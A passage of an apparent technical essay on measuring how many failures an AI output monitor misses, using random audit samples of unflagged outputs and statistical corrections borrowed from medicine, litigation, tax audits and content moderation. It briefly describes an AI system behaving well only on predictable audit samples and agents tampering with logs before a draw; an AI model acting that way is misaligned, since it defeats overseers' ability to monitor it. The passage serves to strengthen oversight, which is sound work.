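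Among catheterized patients, the models had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.77. The researchers also ran them on 65,854 emergency-department visits after which the patient had neither catheterization nor a stress test. Without either test, the state of these patients' arteries was unknown, so the researchers checked whether they had a major cardiac event within 30 days, which happened after 12.7% of the visits. On these visits, the AUCs were between 0.38 and 0.48, worse than the 0.5 expected from random ranking.

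Selective testing can reverse a model's risk ranking. Suppose 1,000 patients have normal ECGs and 20 of them have a heart condition that an ECG doesn't show. Doctors notice other signs, such as chest pain, and test 18 of the 20, along with 49 of the 980 healthy patients. Among the 67 patients tested, 27% have the condition, so a model trained on them would predict high risk for patients with normal ECGs. Among the 933 untested patients, the rate is 0.2%.

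The models' performance depended on what they were trained to predict. One trained to recognise fully blocked arteries, which often show on the ECG, had an AUC of 0.71 among untested patients. Another trained to predict unstable angina, which may not show on the ECG, had an AUC of 0.31. Cardiac events occurred at a rate of 34.3% in the tenth of patients this model scored as safest, compared with 5.7% in the tenth it scored as most at risk.

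In a simulation, weights that depended only on the ECG did not fix the problem, and the AUC stayed at 0.38. Weighting by each patient's true probability of being tested, which depended on clinical signs the model never saw, raised it to 0.64. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* therefore advises choosing targets that are visible in a model's input and evaluating models on patients outside the testing pathway.

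Events during the 30-day follow-up are an imperfect proxy for missed heart conditions, because a missed condition doesn't always lead to an event in that time and events can have other causes. The proxy is good enough to reveal a reversed ranking but not to count the missed cases.

### The elusion test in litigation

In US lawsuits, each side may have to hand over relevant documents from collections far too large to read. Lawyers use search terms or a trained classifier to find them, and call the remaining documents the *null set*. In an *elusion test*, they read a random sample of the null set and calculate the share that is relevant, which is the residual failure rate. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, a law firm's note, describes the test as common where software classifies the documents, and reports a ruling that extended it to a case where the parties had agreed on keyword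 searches.

In a patent dispute between two companies, Deal Genius and O2COOL, the court appointed Philip Favro as special master to settle their arguments over documents. His July 2023 *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* describes how Deal Genius searched the email of five people and produced 54 documents. The remaining 590,706 documents, called the null set, included some that no search had matched and some that people had read and judged irrelevant. Deal Genius read a random sample of 2,397 documents from the null set and found two that were relevant.

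That is an elusion rate of 0.08%. The null set had since grown to 662,502 documents, and Favro estimated that about 530 of them were relevant. The estimate is very uncertain because the sample contained only two relevant documents. Even for the original null set, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 to about 1,800 relevant documents.

Elusion rates are easy to misread, for the same reason that residual failure rates are. Favro gives 2% as an example of a benchmark below which the parties might agree to stop searching. In this null set, 2% would have meant about 11,800 missed documents, more than 200 times as many as the searches had produced. Lawyers also use elusion rates to estimate recall, as ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* explains. Counting only the 54 documents, recall in this case would be about 10%. (Earlier efforts in the case had produced well over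 2,000 documents, so the share of all relevant documents that Deal Genius handed over was probably higher.)

After the test, O2COOL proposed another search term, which matched 28 documents in the null set, all of them relevant. The test's sample had included none of the 28, which Favro took as a warning about the test. But the sample covered only 0.4% of the null set, so it had an 89% chance of missing all of them. Finding 28 relevant documents is also consistent with an estimate of several hundred.

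He was also concerned that the null set contained many emails from outside the relevant period. These lower the elusion rate without changing the number of relevant documents missed, and reviewers spend most of their time reading them. An operator has the same problem if its unflagged traffic is mostly error messages and one-word replies.

Favro ordered Deal Genius to review 50 more documents that a broader search term had matched. He acknowledged that reading more than 660,000 documents to find a few hundred would be disproportionate. The random sample showed that relevant documents remained, and a targeted search then found some of them with little extra work.

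### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service can audit only a small share of tax returns, so it scores them and mostly audits those that seem likely to understate the tax owed. Its National Research Program also audits returns chosen at random, including ones with low scores.

Targeted audits bring in more money per audit, but the agency can't use them to estimate how much tax goes unpaid on the returns its formula ranks low. It also can't tell from targeted audits alone whether the formula is useful. Suppose auditors find underpayment in 60% of the returns they target. The formula is useful if random audits find underpayment in 20% of returns, but worthless if they also find it in 60%.

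Random audits also supply data for improving the formula, because they include returns that the old formula scored as harmless. The agency uses the results to update its scoring and to estimate total unpaid tax.

These audits burden some honest taxpayers, who have to produce records even though nothing about their returns looked wrong. Even a thorough audit can miss cash income that nobody recorded, so the agency raises its estimates to account for income that auditors probably missed. The published total therefore depends on a statistical assumption as well as on the audits.

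### Samples of views on Facebook and YouTube

Social media companies publish the number of posts they remove, which is a count of what their detection caught. YouTube removed nearly 9.6 million individual videos in the first three months of 2021, but that figure doesn't show how much prohibited material people still saw. To measure that, YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, take random samples of views.

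Facebook (2019) compares sampling posts by views to air-quality testing. A post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once, so the rate measures how often people see bad posts, not how many exist. The company calls this rate *prevalence*, but it is closer to a residual failure rate weighted by audience. The sample excludes posts that the company blocked before anyone saw them, but includes those that its systems missed, that reviewers wrongly cleared, or that people saw before the company acted.

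Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives these shares of views:

| Violating content | Last quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

Meta attributes the increases to events in the world, and the fall in nudity to language models deployed to close gaps in enforcement. But it had announced in March that its next reports would also reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. If similar models both remove posts and label the sample, the measurement would miss the same kinds of nudity that the removals miss. Outsiders have little means of checking this, and *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found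 that the company's exact method was unclear.

Outsiders know more about how YouTube calculates its *violative view rate*, the estimated share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. Barnett (2021) assessed the method in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, a report that Google commissioned and paid for. A classifier scores videos, and YouTube sorts views into four bands by score, plus a fifth for videos not yet scored. Every day it draws a random sample of views from each band, and trained reviewers judge the videos. The size of each band's sample depends on how often its videos broke the rules over the previous 90 days.

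Because YouTube samples every risk band, even views of videos that the classifier scored as harmless have some chance of human review. In an example Barnett constructed to resemble real traffic, the lowest-risk band contains 80% of views and gets about half of a daily sample of 4,000. A poor classifier would make the estimate less precise, but not wrong on average. Barnett judged the method statistically sound, but he did not examine the underlying data or the quality of the reviewers' decisions.

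The estimated rate stayed between 0.17% and 0.20% from the start of 2020 to early 2021, when it was 0.18%, plus or minus 0.01 percentage points. YouTube says its margins of error do not account for reviewer mistakes, and it excludes spam and livestreams from the measure. Rule changes can also move the rate. According to YouTube's log of changes, stricter rules on online gambling raised it slightly in 2025.

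When views are sampled, some items never get a verdict, just as some men refused a biopsy. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2019) warns against simply ignoring such items. If violating videos take longer to verify, leaving out the unfinished cases makes the estimated rate too low.

### How AI outputs differ

Reading an AI output usually costs much less than a biopsy or a tax audit, and nobody has to undergo a procedure. At two minutes each, a reviewer could read 3,000 short outputs in 100 hours, but the record of an agent's work over several days may take longer to check than a batch of emails. Patients can decline a biopsy, and AI outputs may also be unavailable because an operator deleted them or promised customers not to store them. The worst-case calculation for the 618 missing biopsies applies to those outputs too.

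Weighting by views suits social media, where one video can reach millions of people, but most chatbot replies have a single reader. An operator might do better to weight outputs by how much damage a failure could cause, so that an agent's changes to a payment system get more attention than its casual replies. The social media rates are also averages over many minor violations. A rate of 0.2% may be tolerable for graphic videos but not for instructions on making a biological weapon.

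Finding a missed failure in an AI's output has few of the side effects that worried Schröder and Kranse, since it doesn't lead to unnecessary surgery. But the failure is usually found after the user has received the output. A biopsy after a normal PSA test can still lead to treatment in time, whereas an audit of past outputs mainly helps with future ones.

Human verdicts on AI outputs are often less reliable than a biopsy. A reviewer may miss an invented citation or a subtle flaw in a program, just as an auditor may miss unrecorded cash. Verdicts can also shift because the review process has changed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in the prevalence of nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, to changes in reviewer training and workflow. Reviewers may also have a stake in the result. Deal Genius judged its own null set, and most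 AI operators would be judging their own flaggers.

Meta may have two people judge an item in the sample it uses to measure wrongful removals, and a third settle any disagreement, according to its *Precision metric*. Reviewing items more than once matters more when failures are rare. Suppose that 0.1% of unflagged outputs are failures, and that reviewers recognise all of them but also mark one sound output in 500 as a failure. The audit would estimate a failure rate of about 0.3%, three times the true rate. In the prostate trial, where about 15% of the men had cancer, the same error rate would have raised that figure by less than 0.2 percentage points.

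## Drawing and reading a random sample of unflagged outputs

Once a week's outputs are in storage, an operator can pick some of the unflagged ones at random and have people read them. Reading this *audit sample* does not change what the original user received, whereas a judge or a lender can fill in a missing outcome only by releasing the defendant or making the loan. The reading does take reviewers' time and reduces users' privacy somewhat.

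### Listing the outputs

A random sample can represent only the outputs on the list it is drawn from. The operator should build that list from the fullest record of what the AI system produced, such as server logs or billing data, rather than from the monitor's own records, because outputs the monitor never checked are also unflagged. At Anthropic in February 2026, these unchecked outputs included the Claude Code work of a fairly small minority of employees who had opted out of monitoring, some because they handled user data. They also included all use of Claude Gov, a version for national security customers that the company did not monitor.

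If the operator has no right to read some of these outputs, it should still count them where it can and treat them like the missing biopsies in the prostate trial.

A court order shows what happens when the list being sampled is incomplete. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018), the United States District Court, N.D. Illinois, told the parties to check their document searches with a random sample of the documents that remained after keyword searches and other culling. The order assumes that this collection is complete. A document that a keyword search had wrongly removed could not be selected, so the estimate of recall would not cover it.

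### Choosing the unit

The operator also has to decide what a reviewer judges as one item, and this choice determines what counts as a miss.

| Unit | A miss is | Reviewers may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Single output | A failed output that the flagger passed | Failures that show only when one output is compared with another |
| Conversation | A conversation with a failure and no flag | Harm spread over several conversations |
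| Agent run | A run with a failure and no flag at any step | Harm that several runs produce together |
| Account | An account with a failure and no flag in the period | Users who work together from separate accounts |

Suppose 100 conversations each contain five failed outputs, and the flagger flags one of the five in each. Its recall is 20% if the unit is an output and 100% if the unit is a conversation. The 100% figure is fair if reviewers read the whole conversation whenever they open a flag. If they read only the flagged output, they miss 400 failures, and the 20% figure is the better one to use.

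The unit also affects how common a problem appears. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The two definitions differ slightly. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. These figures count signs of distress in users, not failures by ChatGPT, but a failure rate would vary with the unit in the same way.

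Reviewers will miss some failures if each sampled unit is too small. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automated gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In one type of test, a customer asks for the total for a flat white, asks two questions about coffee, and then tells the agent to confirm the order. To judge whether the agent orders the right thing, a reviewer has to look back three turns to see what the agent had proposed. The gate missed defects partly because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests, but a person who saw only the agent's last reply would also have missed many of them. The test conversations deliberately included many cases of this kind, so they don't show how common such defects are in conversations with real customers.

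Even a whole conversation may be too small a unit to sample. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases where one conversation contains subtle signs of harmful intent and a later one contains a related request that looks harmless by itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether researchers understand the work AI does for them. It defines each unit by its purpose and effect, so one unit might cover hundreds of agent runs.

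Larger units take longer to read and reveal more about the user. A sensible rule is to choose the smallest unit in which the failure would be visible, and to draw separate samples if different failures need different units. An operator can also sample single outputs and show the reviewer the earlier conversation as context, but ask for a verdict only on the sampled output. If the reviewer judges the whole conversation instead, the operator has to correct for length, because a conversation with ten outputs was about ten times as likely to be selected as a conversation with one.

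### Drawing the sample

The simplest rule gives every unflagged output the same chance of selection, regardless of the flagger's score. In the shared example, drawing 2,000 of the 990,000 unflagged outputs gives each one an inclusion probability of 1 in 495, so each failure in the sample represents 495 failures among the unflagged outputs. An operator can also give some groups a higher chance, as long as no group's chance is zero. The operator should store the inclusion probability with each sampled output, because it may be hard to reconstruct once the rule has changed.

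Taking every 495th output, or everything from Tuesday morning, would be easier than sampling at random, but people and software could predict which outputs would be chosen. An AI system that did so could behave well on those outputs and differently on the rest. Employees whose product is under audit could also take more care on the days being sampled.

To prevent this, the operator can draw the sample after the outputs are logged, using random numbers that nobody could have known when the system produced the outputs. If the operator keeps the *seed*, the starting number from which software generates the rest, someone else can repeat the draw and check that nobody swapped an item. The AI system must also be unable to edit or delete the log before the draw. Such tampering is a concern with agents that have wide access to a company's computers.

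### Hiding the flag

A reviewer who knows that the flagger passed an output has a reason to pass it too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. Participants anchored on the score, and it did not make their decisions more accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results on 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two leading answers helped when the model was right but gave no significant benefit when it was wrong, and people adopted its wrong answers more often than not. An audit is meant to find the flagger's mistakes, so it needs reviewers whose verdicts don't depend on the flagger's.

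The chicken case has a practical way of achieving this. Where lawyers used software to exclude documents, the order required a sample of 3,000:

- 500 documents that the review had identified as relevant
- 500 that a person had read and judged irrelevant
- 2,000 that the software had excluded and nobody had read

The parties had to combine these into one pile with no sign of where each document came from or how anyone had judged it before. A lawyer who knew the case then read them all. Multiplying the share of relevant documents in each group by the group's size gives the totals needed to estimate recall. The Illinois court treated a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but the number was not decisive because it also mattered whether the missed documents contained anything new or important.

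In the shared example, the operator could mix its 2,000 unflagged outputs with 500 randomly chosen flagged ones. At a precision of 20%, about 100 of those 500 would be failures reviewers had already confirmed. The audit's reviewers then can't assume that an output is harmless, and their verdicts on the 100 known failures show whether they apply the same standard as the regular reviewers. If they judge 30 of the 100 harmless, the operator can't directly compare the audit's count of missed failures with the 2,000 failures from ordinary review.

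Reviewers need to see the original text of every output, laid out in the same way. If the operator replaced flagged outputs with a refusal, or stored them in a different format, reviewers could still tell which ones were flagged even with the flag hidden.

### Why readers miss rare failures

People tend to miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

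*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners were not reliably less prone to the effect than novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high.

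Attention also matters. From an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026).

Anthropic suspects something similar among its own employees. Claude Code usually asks them to approve commands that are not on a permitted list, and the company found this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It suggested that nearly all such reviews turn up nothing malicious, which leads to "a low level of user caution". This explanation is not the result of an experiment. It also concerns people approving commands in the middle of other work, who may be less careful than people whose job is to look for failures.

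Most of the laboratory studies had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, whereas failures might make up 0.1% of an audit sample. Participants also searched for objects in images, but deciding whether an output breaks a rule is closer to classification, where the bias can go the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people who got no feedback broadened their idea of a category as examples of it became rarer. Audit reviewers may therefore miss real failures or start to count trivial faults as failures. An operator can find out which by giving them outputs whose correct verdict it already knows.

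Adding known failures to the sample can also make reviewers more alert. Airport security systems already project images of weapons into scans of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with a known target helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with no noticeable rise in false alarms. But when students looked for two letters, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the added trials. Mixing in known requests for weapons instructions might therefore do little to help a reviewer notice an invented citation.

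Mixing in examples with known answers can also cause false alarms. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people labelled images of blood cells on a commercial platform. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. The platform also mixed in images with known answers and told people whether they had labelled those correctly. Raising the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20% to 50% led people to miss fewer cancerous cells but raise more false alarms.

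### False alarms and second readings

Suppose 2 of the 2,000 unflagged outputs in the sample are failures. If reviewers label every output correctly, the operator multiplies 2 by 495 and correctly estimates 990 misses. If reviewers catch both failures but also mark 0.5% of sound outputs as failures, they add about 10 false alarms, which brings the count to 12 and the estimate to 5,940. The operator would then conclude that the flagger's recall is 25% when it is really 67%.

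A second reviewer can remove most of this error by checking only the 12 apparent failures:

| First reading and check | Apparent failures | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer errors | 2 | 990 | 67% |
| 0.5% false alarms, no check | 12 | 5,940 | 25% |
| Second reviewer clears 5 of the 10 false alarms | 7 | 3,465 | 37% |
| Second reviewer clears 9 of the 10 | 3 | 1,485 | 57% |

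If the two reviewers made mistakes independently, the second would clear nearly all of the false alarms. But an ambiguous output may mislead both of them, so the second reviewer should have more expertise or more time. The second reviewer should also not know which outputs the first marked as failures. The operator can arrange this by mixing the 12 with outputs that the first reviewer passed.

To find real failures that the first reviewer passed, the second reviewer has to read passed outputs as well as apparent failures. The operator then needs a way to settle disagreements. In the coffee study, two people independently read the same 80 conversations without seeing the AI judge's verdicts. One reported defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. They disagreed on 8 others, and 7 of those had a real defect that one reader had missed. Counting only the conversations that both reported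 would have identified 8 of at least 15 with real defects.

Majority voting has a similar weakness. In data that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, people missed 51.1% of cancerous cells when these made up 10% of the images, and majority votes among seven people missed an even larger share. Voting cancels out individual mistakes but reinforces a bias that most voters share. It is better for someone to look again whenever any reviewer reports a problem, and to decide on the evidence.

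Sometimes reviewers disagree about the standard itself. OpenAI reports that mental health clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's responses to people in distress were desirable. Reading the responses more carefully might not have raised agreement much. An operator with this problem needs a more specific standard, or should report how the estimate changes when the standard is interpreted strictly and leniently.

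### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An operator that knows how often its reviewers make mistakes can correct the estimate arithmetically. Epidemiologists use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. Let *r* be the true failure rate among unflagged outputs and *q* the share that reviewers mark as failures. Let *Se* (sensitivity) be the share of real failures that they mark, and *Sp* (specificity) the share of sound outputs that they pass. Reviewers mark some real failures and some sound outputs, so

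*q* = *Se* × *r* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *r*)

Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

In the example, *q* is 12 / 2,000, or 0.6%. With a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.5%, the formula gives *r* = 0.001 / 0.995, which is about 0.1%, or 995 misses. This is almost exactly right, but only because we assumed the correct specificity. Small changes in it have a large effect:

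| Assumed specificity | Estimated misses |
|---|---|
| 99.3% | −997 |
| 99.4% | 0 |
| 99.5% | 995 |
| 99.6% | 1,988 |
| 99.7% | 2,979 |

To measure a specificity of 99.5% to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, the operator would need verdicts on about 19,000 outputs already known to be sound, nearly ten times as many as the audit contains. Even when the specificity is known exactly, chance can spoil the estimate because the number of false alarms varies around 10. About one time in five it will be 7 or fewer, and the formula will then give a negative number of misses.

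Edwards and colleagues use real data from 225 pregnant people who took a rapid HIV test in East Africa. Twelve of them, or 5.3%, tested positive. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimated infection rate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with a rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

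The formula is undefined if reviewers are equally likely to mark sound and failed outputs as failures, because the denominator is then zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable near that point and that its margin of error can widen sharply.

Audits of rare failures will usually have a different problem, which is that the share of outputs reviewers mark is close to their false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier with a specificity of 96.8%, so its correction was valid only for observed rates of at least 3.2%, and lower rates became zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where one specificity figure came from three labels, three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. An operator that rounds a negative result up to zero should not report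 that the flagger missed nothing, because reviewers' mistakes have hidden whatever failures the sample contained.

The margin of error should also reflect uncertainty about the test's accuracy. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) objects that researchers often apply the formula as if they knew that accuracy, when they have only estimated it. Rogan and Gladen's own interval accounts for this uncertainty but performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts the correction to AI judges and includes a confidence interval.

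An operator who skipped the audit and applied the formula to the flagger would need to know the flagger's sensitivity, which is the recall the operator is trying to find. The coffee company's gate is an extreme case. It flagged nothing, so the formula's estimate can't be above zero whatever the gate's specificity, even though reviewers had confirmed 23 defects.

When failures are rare, checking 12 outputs again takes less work and is more reliable than correcting for false alarms afterwards. The formula is more useful for real failures that reviewers overlook. If second readings have removed the false alarms and reviewers recognise 70% of real failures, an estimate of 693 misses becomes 693 / 0.7 = 990. An error in the 70% matters less here, since a sensitivity from 60% to 80% would give between about 870 and 1,160 misses.

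### Failures that no reader recognises

An operator can measure sensitivity only on failures that someone or something has already identified, so the measurement leaves out the kinds that everybody overlooks. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, could study such failures because software, not a reader, determined which items were defective. An AI model wrote short Python functions, and a function was defective if it passed the tests the model could see but failed a hidden set. Other AI models then read 110 defective functions along with their written specifications. After 20 readings by three families of models, 57 of the 110 had never been flagged. After 40 readings by six families, 32 were still unflagged.

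Repeated reading can leave many defects undetected and also produce false alarms. The 20 readings missed 57 defective functions and flagged 36% of the correct ones. The readers were AI models, so these figures don't measure what people would have missed.

In 44 of the 57 cases, two AI raters later judged that the specification did not settle what the hidden tests expected. The readers could hardly have recognised breaches of unwritten rules. Vague standards cause the same problem in AI oversight, so reviewers should be able to answer "the standard does not say" instead of choosing between pass and fail. In another comparison, adding one sentence to the auditor's instructions raised the number of defective functions flagged in a single reading from 10 to 25 out of 56. The sentence told the auditor to look for what the visible tests did not cover, and it may also have raised the number of false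 alarms.

People also miss faults of this kind. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed a defect. Some made only general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise agents as they work. An audit after the event can meet part of this objection if reviewers do more than read the text, such as running the code, opening the cited source, or comparing the agent's report with the log of what it did. For the coffee agent, comparing the customer's basket before and after each turn would reveal an item that nobody had ordered.

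Reviewers may miss some failures even with these checks. The audit estimates the rate of failures that reviewers could recognise with the time and tools they had, so the operator should describe that time and those tools when it reports the result. If the operator keeps the sample, people can reread it when a later method reveals a new kind of failure.

### Reading innocent users' conversations

The main objection to an audit sample is privacy. A flag gives the operator at least some reason to suspect a problem, but a random draw selects conversations without any such reason, and the people in them may have been asking about an illness, a divorce or a dispute at work. Users who know that a stranger might read such a conversation may stop asking for help.

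One reply is that ordinary review already exposes innocent users. In the shared example, 8,000 of the 10,000 flagged outputs that people read each week are false alarms. An audit of 2,000 unflagged outputs would add about a quarter to the number of sound outputs people read. The audit could even reduce that number over time if its results helped the operator build a flagger with fewer false alarms.

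The small chance of selecting any one output is a weaker defense of random review than it seems. Each unflagged output has a 1 in 495 chance of selection, but a person who receives 50 a week has about a 10% chance that reviewers will read at least one of them that week. If the operator repeated the audit every week for a year, the chance would be above 99%. Anyone who defends random review should tell users how likely reviewers are to read at least one of their outputs over a given period. An operator can lower that chance by auditing less often.

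A stronger argument is that missed failures also harm users. Someone in distress who gets a dangerous answer has an interest in the operator finding out, and so do other users who might get the same answer. The operator also owes users evidence that its monitoring works, since the monitoring intrudes on them. These arguments justify reading only as much as the audit needs, so they support sampling single outputs much better than reading everything in an account.

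Courts have faced a similar conflict over random samples of documents. K&L Gates' *In re Lithium Ion Batteries Antitrust Litig*, a law firm's summary of a 2015 order, describes a dispute over a random sample that would give one side access to the other's irrelevant documents. The court approved the sample but restricted who could see it, and required the irrelevant documents and any notes on them to be destroyed within a set time. The owners could also remove any irrelevant document for any reason if they replaced it with a randomly chosen one.

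An operator could adopt the first two safeguards almost unchanged. It could also remove names and contact details before anyone reads the outputs, and avoid assigning reviewers conversations that involve people they know. Unlike chatbot users, the companies in a lawsuit have lawyers to negotiate for them, so the comparison with litigation has limits.

It is harder to keep the estimate accurate if people can remove their conversations from the sample. If they withdraw their most sensitive conversations, and the AI system fails more often in those, replacing them at random will make the estimated failure rate too low. The operator should honour the withdrawals but count them as unread. In the worst case, 20 withdrawals from a sample of 2,000 could all be failures, representing 9,900 misses among all unflagged outputs. Sampling only from volunteers has the same problem on a larger scale.

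An operator could also have a model summarise each conversation so that reviewers never see the original. OpenAI already has a model write short factual notes for ChatGPT about earlier warning signs in rare, high-risk situations, and keeps the notes only for a limited time. Summaries would protect users' privacy, but reviewers would miss any failure the model left out. The operator could more safely have the model replace only identifying details, and have a few authorised people compare some of the edited outputs with the originals.

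## Choosing the sample size and estimating what was missed

Suppose an operator draws *n* unflagged outputs at random, each with the same chance of selection, and reviewers find *k* failures among them. Let *N*₀ be the number of unflagged outputs, *N* the number of all outputs, and *A* the number of failures that people confirmed among the flagged ones. Three estimates follow:

- Misses: *C* = *N*₀ × *k* / *n*
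- Prevalence: (*A* + *C*) / *N*
- Recall: *A* / (*A* + *C*)

In the shared example, *N*₀ is 990,000 and *A* is 2,000. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged outputs and find 2 failures, each of the two represents 990 failures in the unread pile. The estimates are 1,980 misses, a prevalence of 0.4% and a recall of 50%. (All the calculations here take the reviewers' final verdicts as correct.)

### How far off the estimate could be

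Another draw of 1,000 outputs could easily have contained no failures, or five. An exact 95% confidence interval accounts for this variation. Its lower limit is the failure rate at which only 2.5% of samples would contain two or more failures, and its upper limit is the rate at which only 2.5% would contain two or fewer. For 2 failures in 1,000 readings, the limits are 0.024% and 0.72%, or about 240 to 7,130 misses. Recall is therefore between 22% and 89%.

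Many people would instead use the normal approximation, which goes 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. (The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth over repeated draws.) Here it gives a range of −760 to 4,720 misses. The lower limit is impossible, and the upper limit implies recall of at least 30%, whereas the exact method gives a lower limit of 22%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) uses exact limits throughout and cites earlier work showing that approximate intervals for recall contain the true value less often than they should.

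More readings narrow the interval, but slowly. The table assumes that reviewers keep finding 2 failures per 1,000:

| Outputs read | Failures found | 95% interval for misses | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 240 to 7,130 | 22% to 89% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 950 to 3,640 | 35% to 68% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 1,210 to 3,060 | 40% to 62% |
| 20,000 | 40 | 1,410 to 2,700 | 43% to 59% |

The relative width of the interval depends mostly on how many failures reviewers find, and hardly at all on the share of traffic they read. An operator with a hundred times as much traffic would get the same interval for the failure rate from the same 1,000 readings.

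Estimating recall also requires *A*, which the operator in the example knows because people read every flagged output. An operator whose reviewers read only some of them has to estimate both the failures caught and the failures missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari combine a lower limit on the failures caught with an upper limit on those missed. If reviewers read a random 2,000 of the 10,000 flagged outputs and confirm 400 failures, the flagger caught at least about 1,830. The lower limit on recall then falls only from 22% to 20%, because nearly all the uncertainty still comes from the unflagged outputs.

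### The Begg–Greenes correction

Medical researchers use a formula that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 to correct a test's sensitivity for verification bias. Let *f*₁ be the share of patients with positive tests who had the definitive check, and *f*₂ the share of patients with negative tests who had it. If the check found disease in *a* of the positives and *c* of the negatives, then

corrected sensitivity = (*a* / *f*₁) / (*a* / *f*₁ + *c* / *f*₂)

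In the audit, people read every flagged output, so *f*₁ is 1 and *a* / *f*₁ is 2,000. They read 1,000 of the 990,000 unflagged outputs, so *f*₂ is 1/990, and the 2 failures they found there become an estimated 1,980. The corrected sensitivity is 2,000 / 3,980, or 50%, the same as the earlier recall estimate. The two methods are the same calculation, inverse probability weighting with one weight for flagged outputs and another for unflagged ones.

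The formula needs positivity and ignorability, as Day and colleagues explain, and drawing unflagged outputs at random satisfies both.

Chance can still change the estimate a lot. In the imaging example of Cronin and Vickers, 40 patients with normal scans had a biopsy and 5 had cancer, which gave a corrected sensitivity of 57%. It would have been 69% with 3 cancers, 87% with 1 and 100% with none. A different result for one patient out of 500 can change the estimate by ten percentage points or more. The audit of 1,000 outputs depends just as heavily on a few results. Estimated recall is 100% if reviewers find no failures, 67% if they find one, 50% if they find two and 40% if they find three.

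Cronin and Vickers measured the effect in their simulation of 5,000 patients, a tenth of them with the disease, using a test with a true AUC of 0.750. They hid the disease status of some patients, applied the correction, and repeated this 2,000 times under each of several patterns of checking:

| Patients checked | Where the checks fell | Middle 95% of corrected AUCs | 95% intervals that contained the true AUC |
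|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Mostly high test results | 0.577 to 0.860 | 77% |
| 60% | More often high test results | 0.713 to 0.786 | 93% |
| 10% | Spread fairly evenly | 0.677 to 0.820 | 93% |
| 60% | Almost none among the lowest third of results | 0.552 to 0.819 | 67% |

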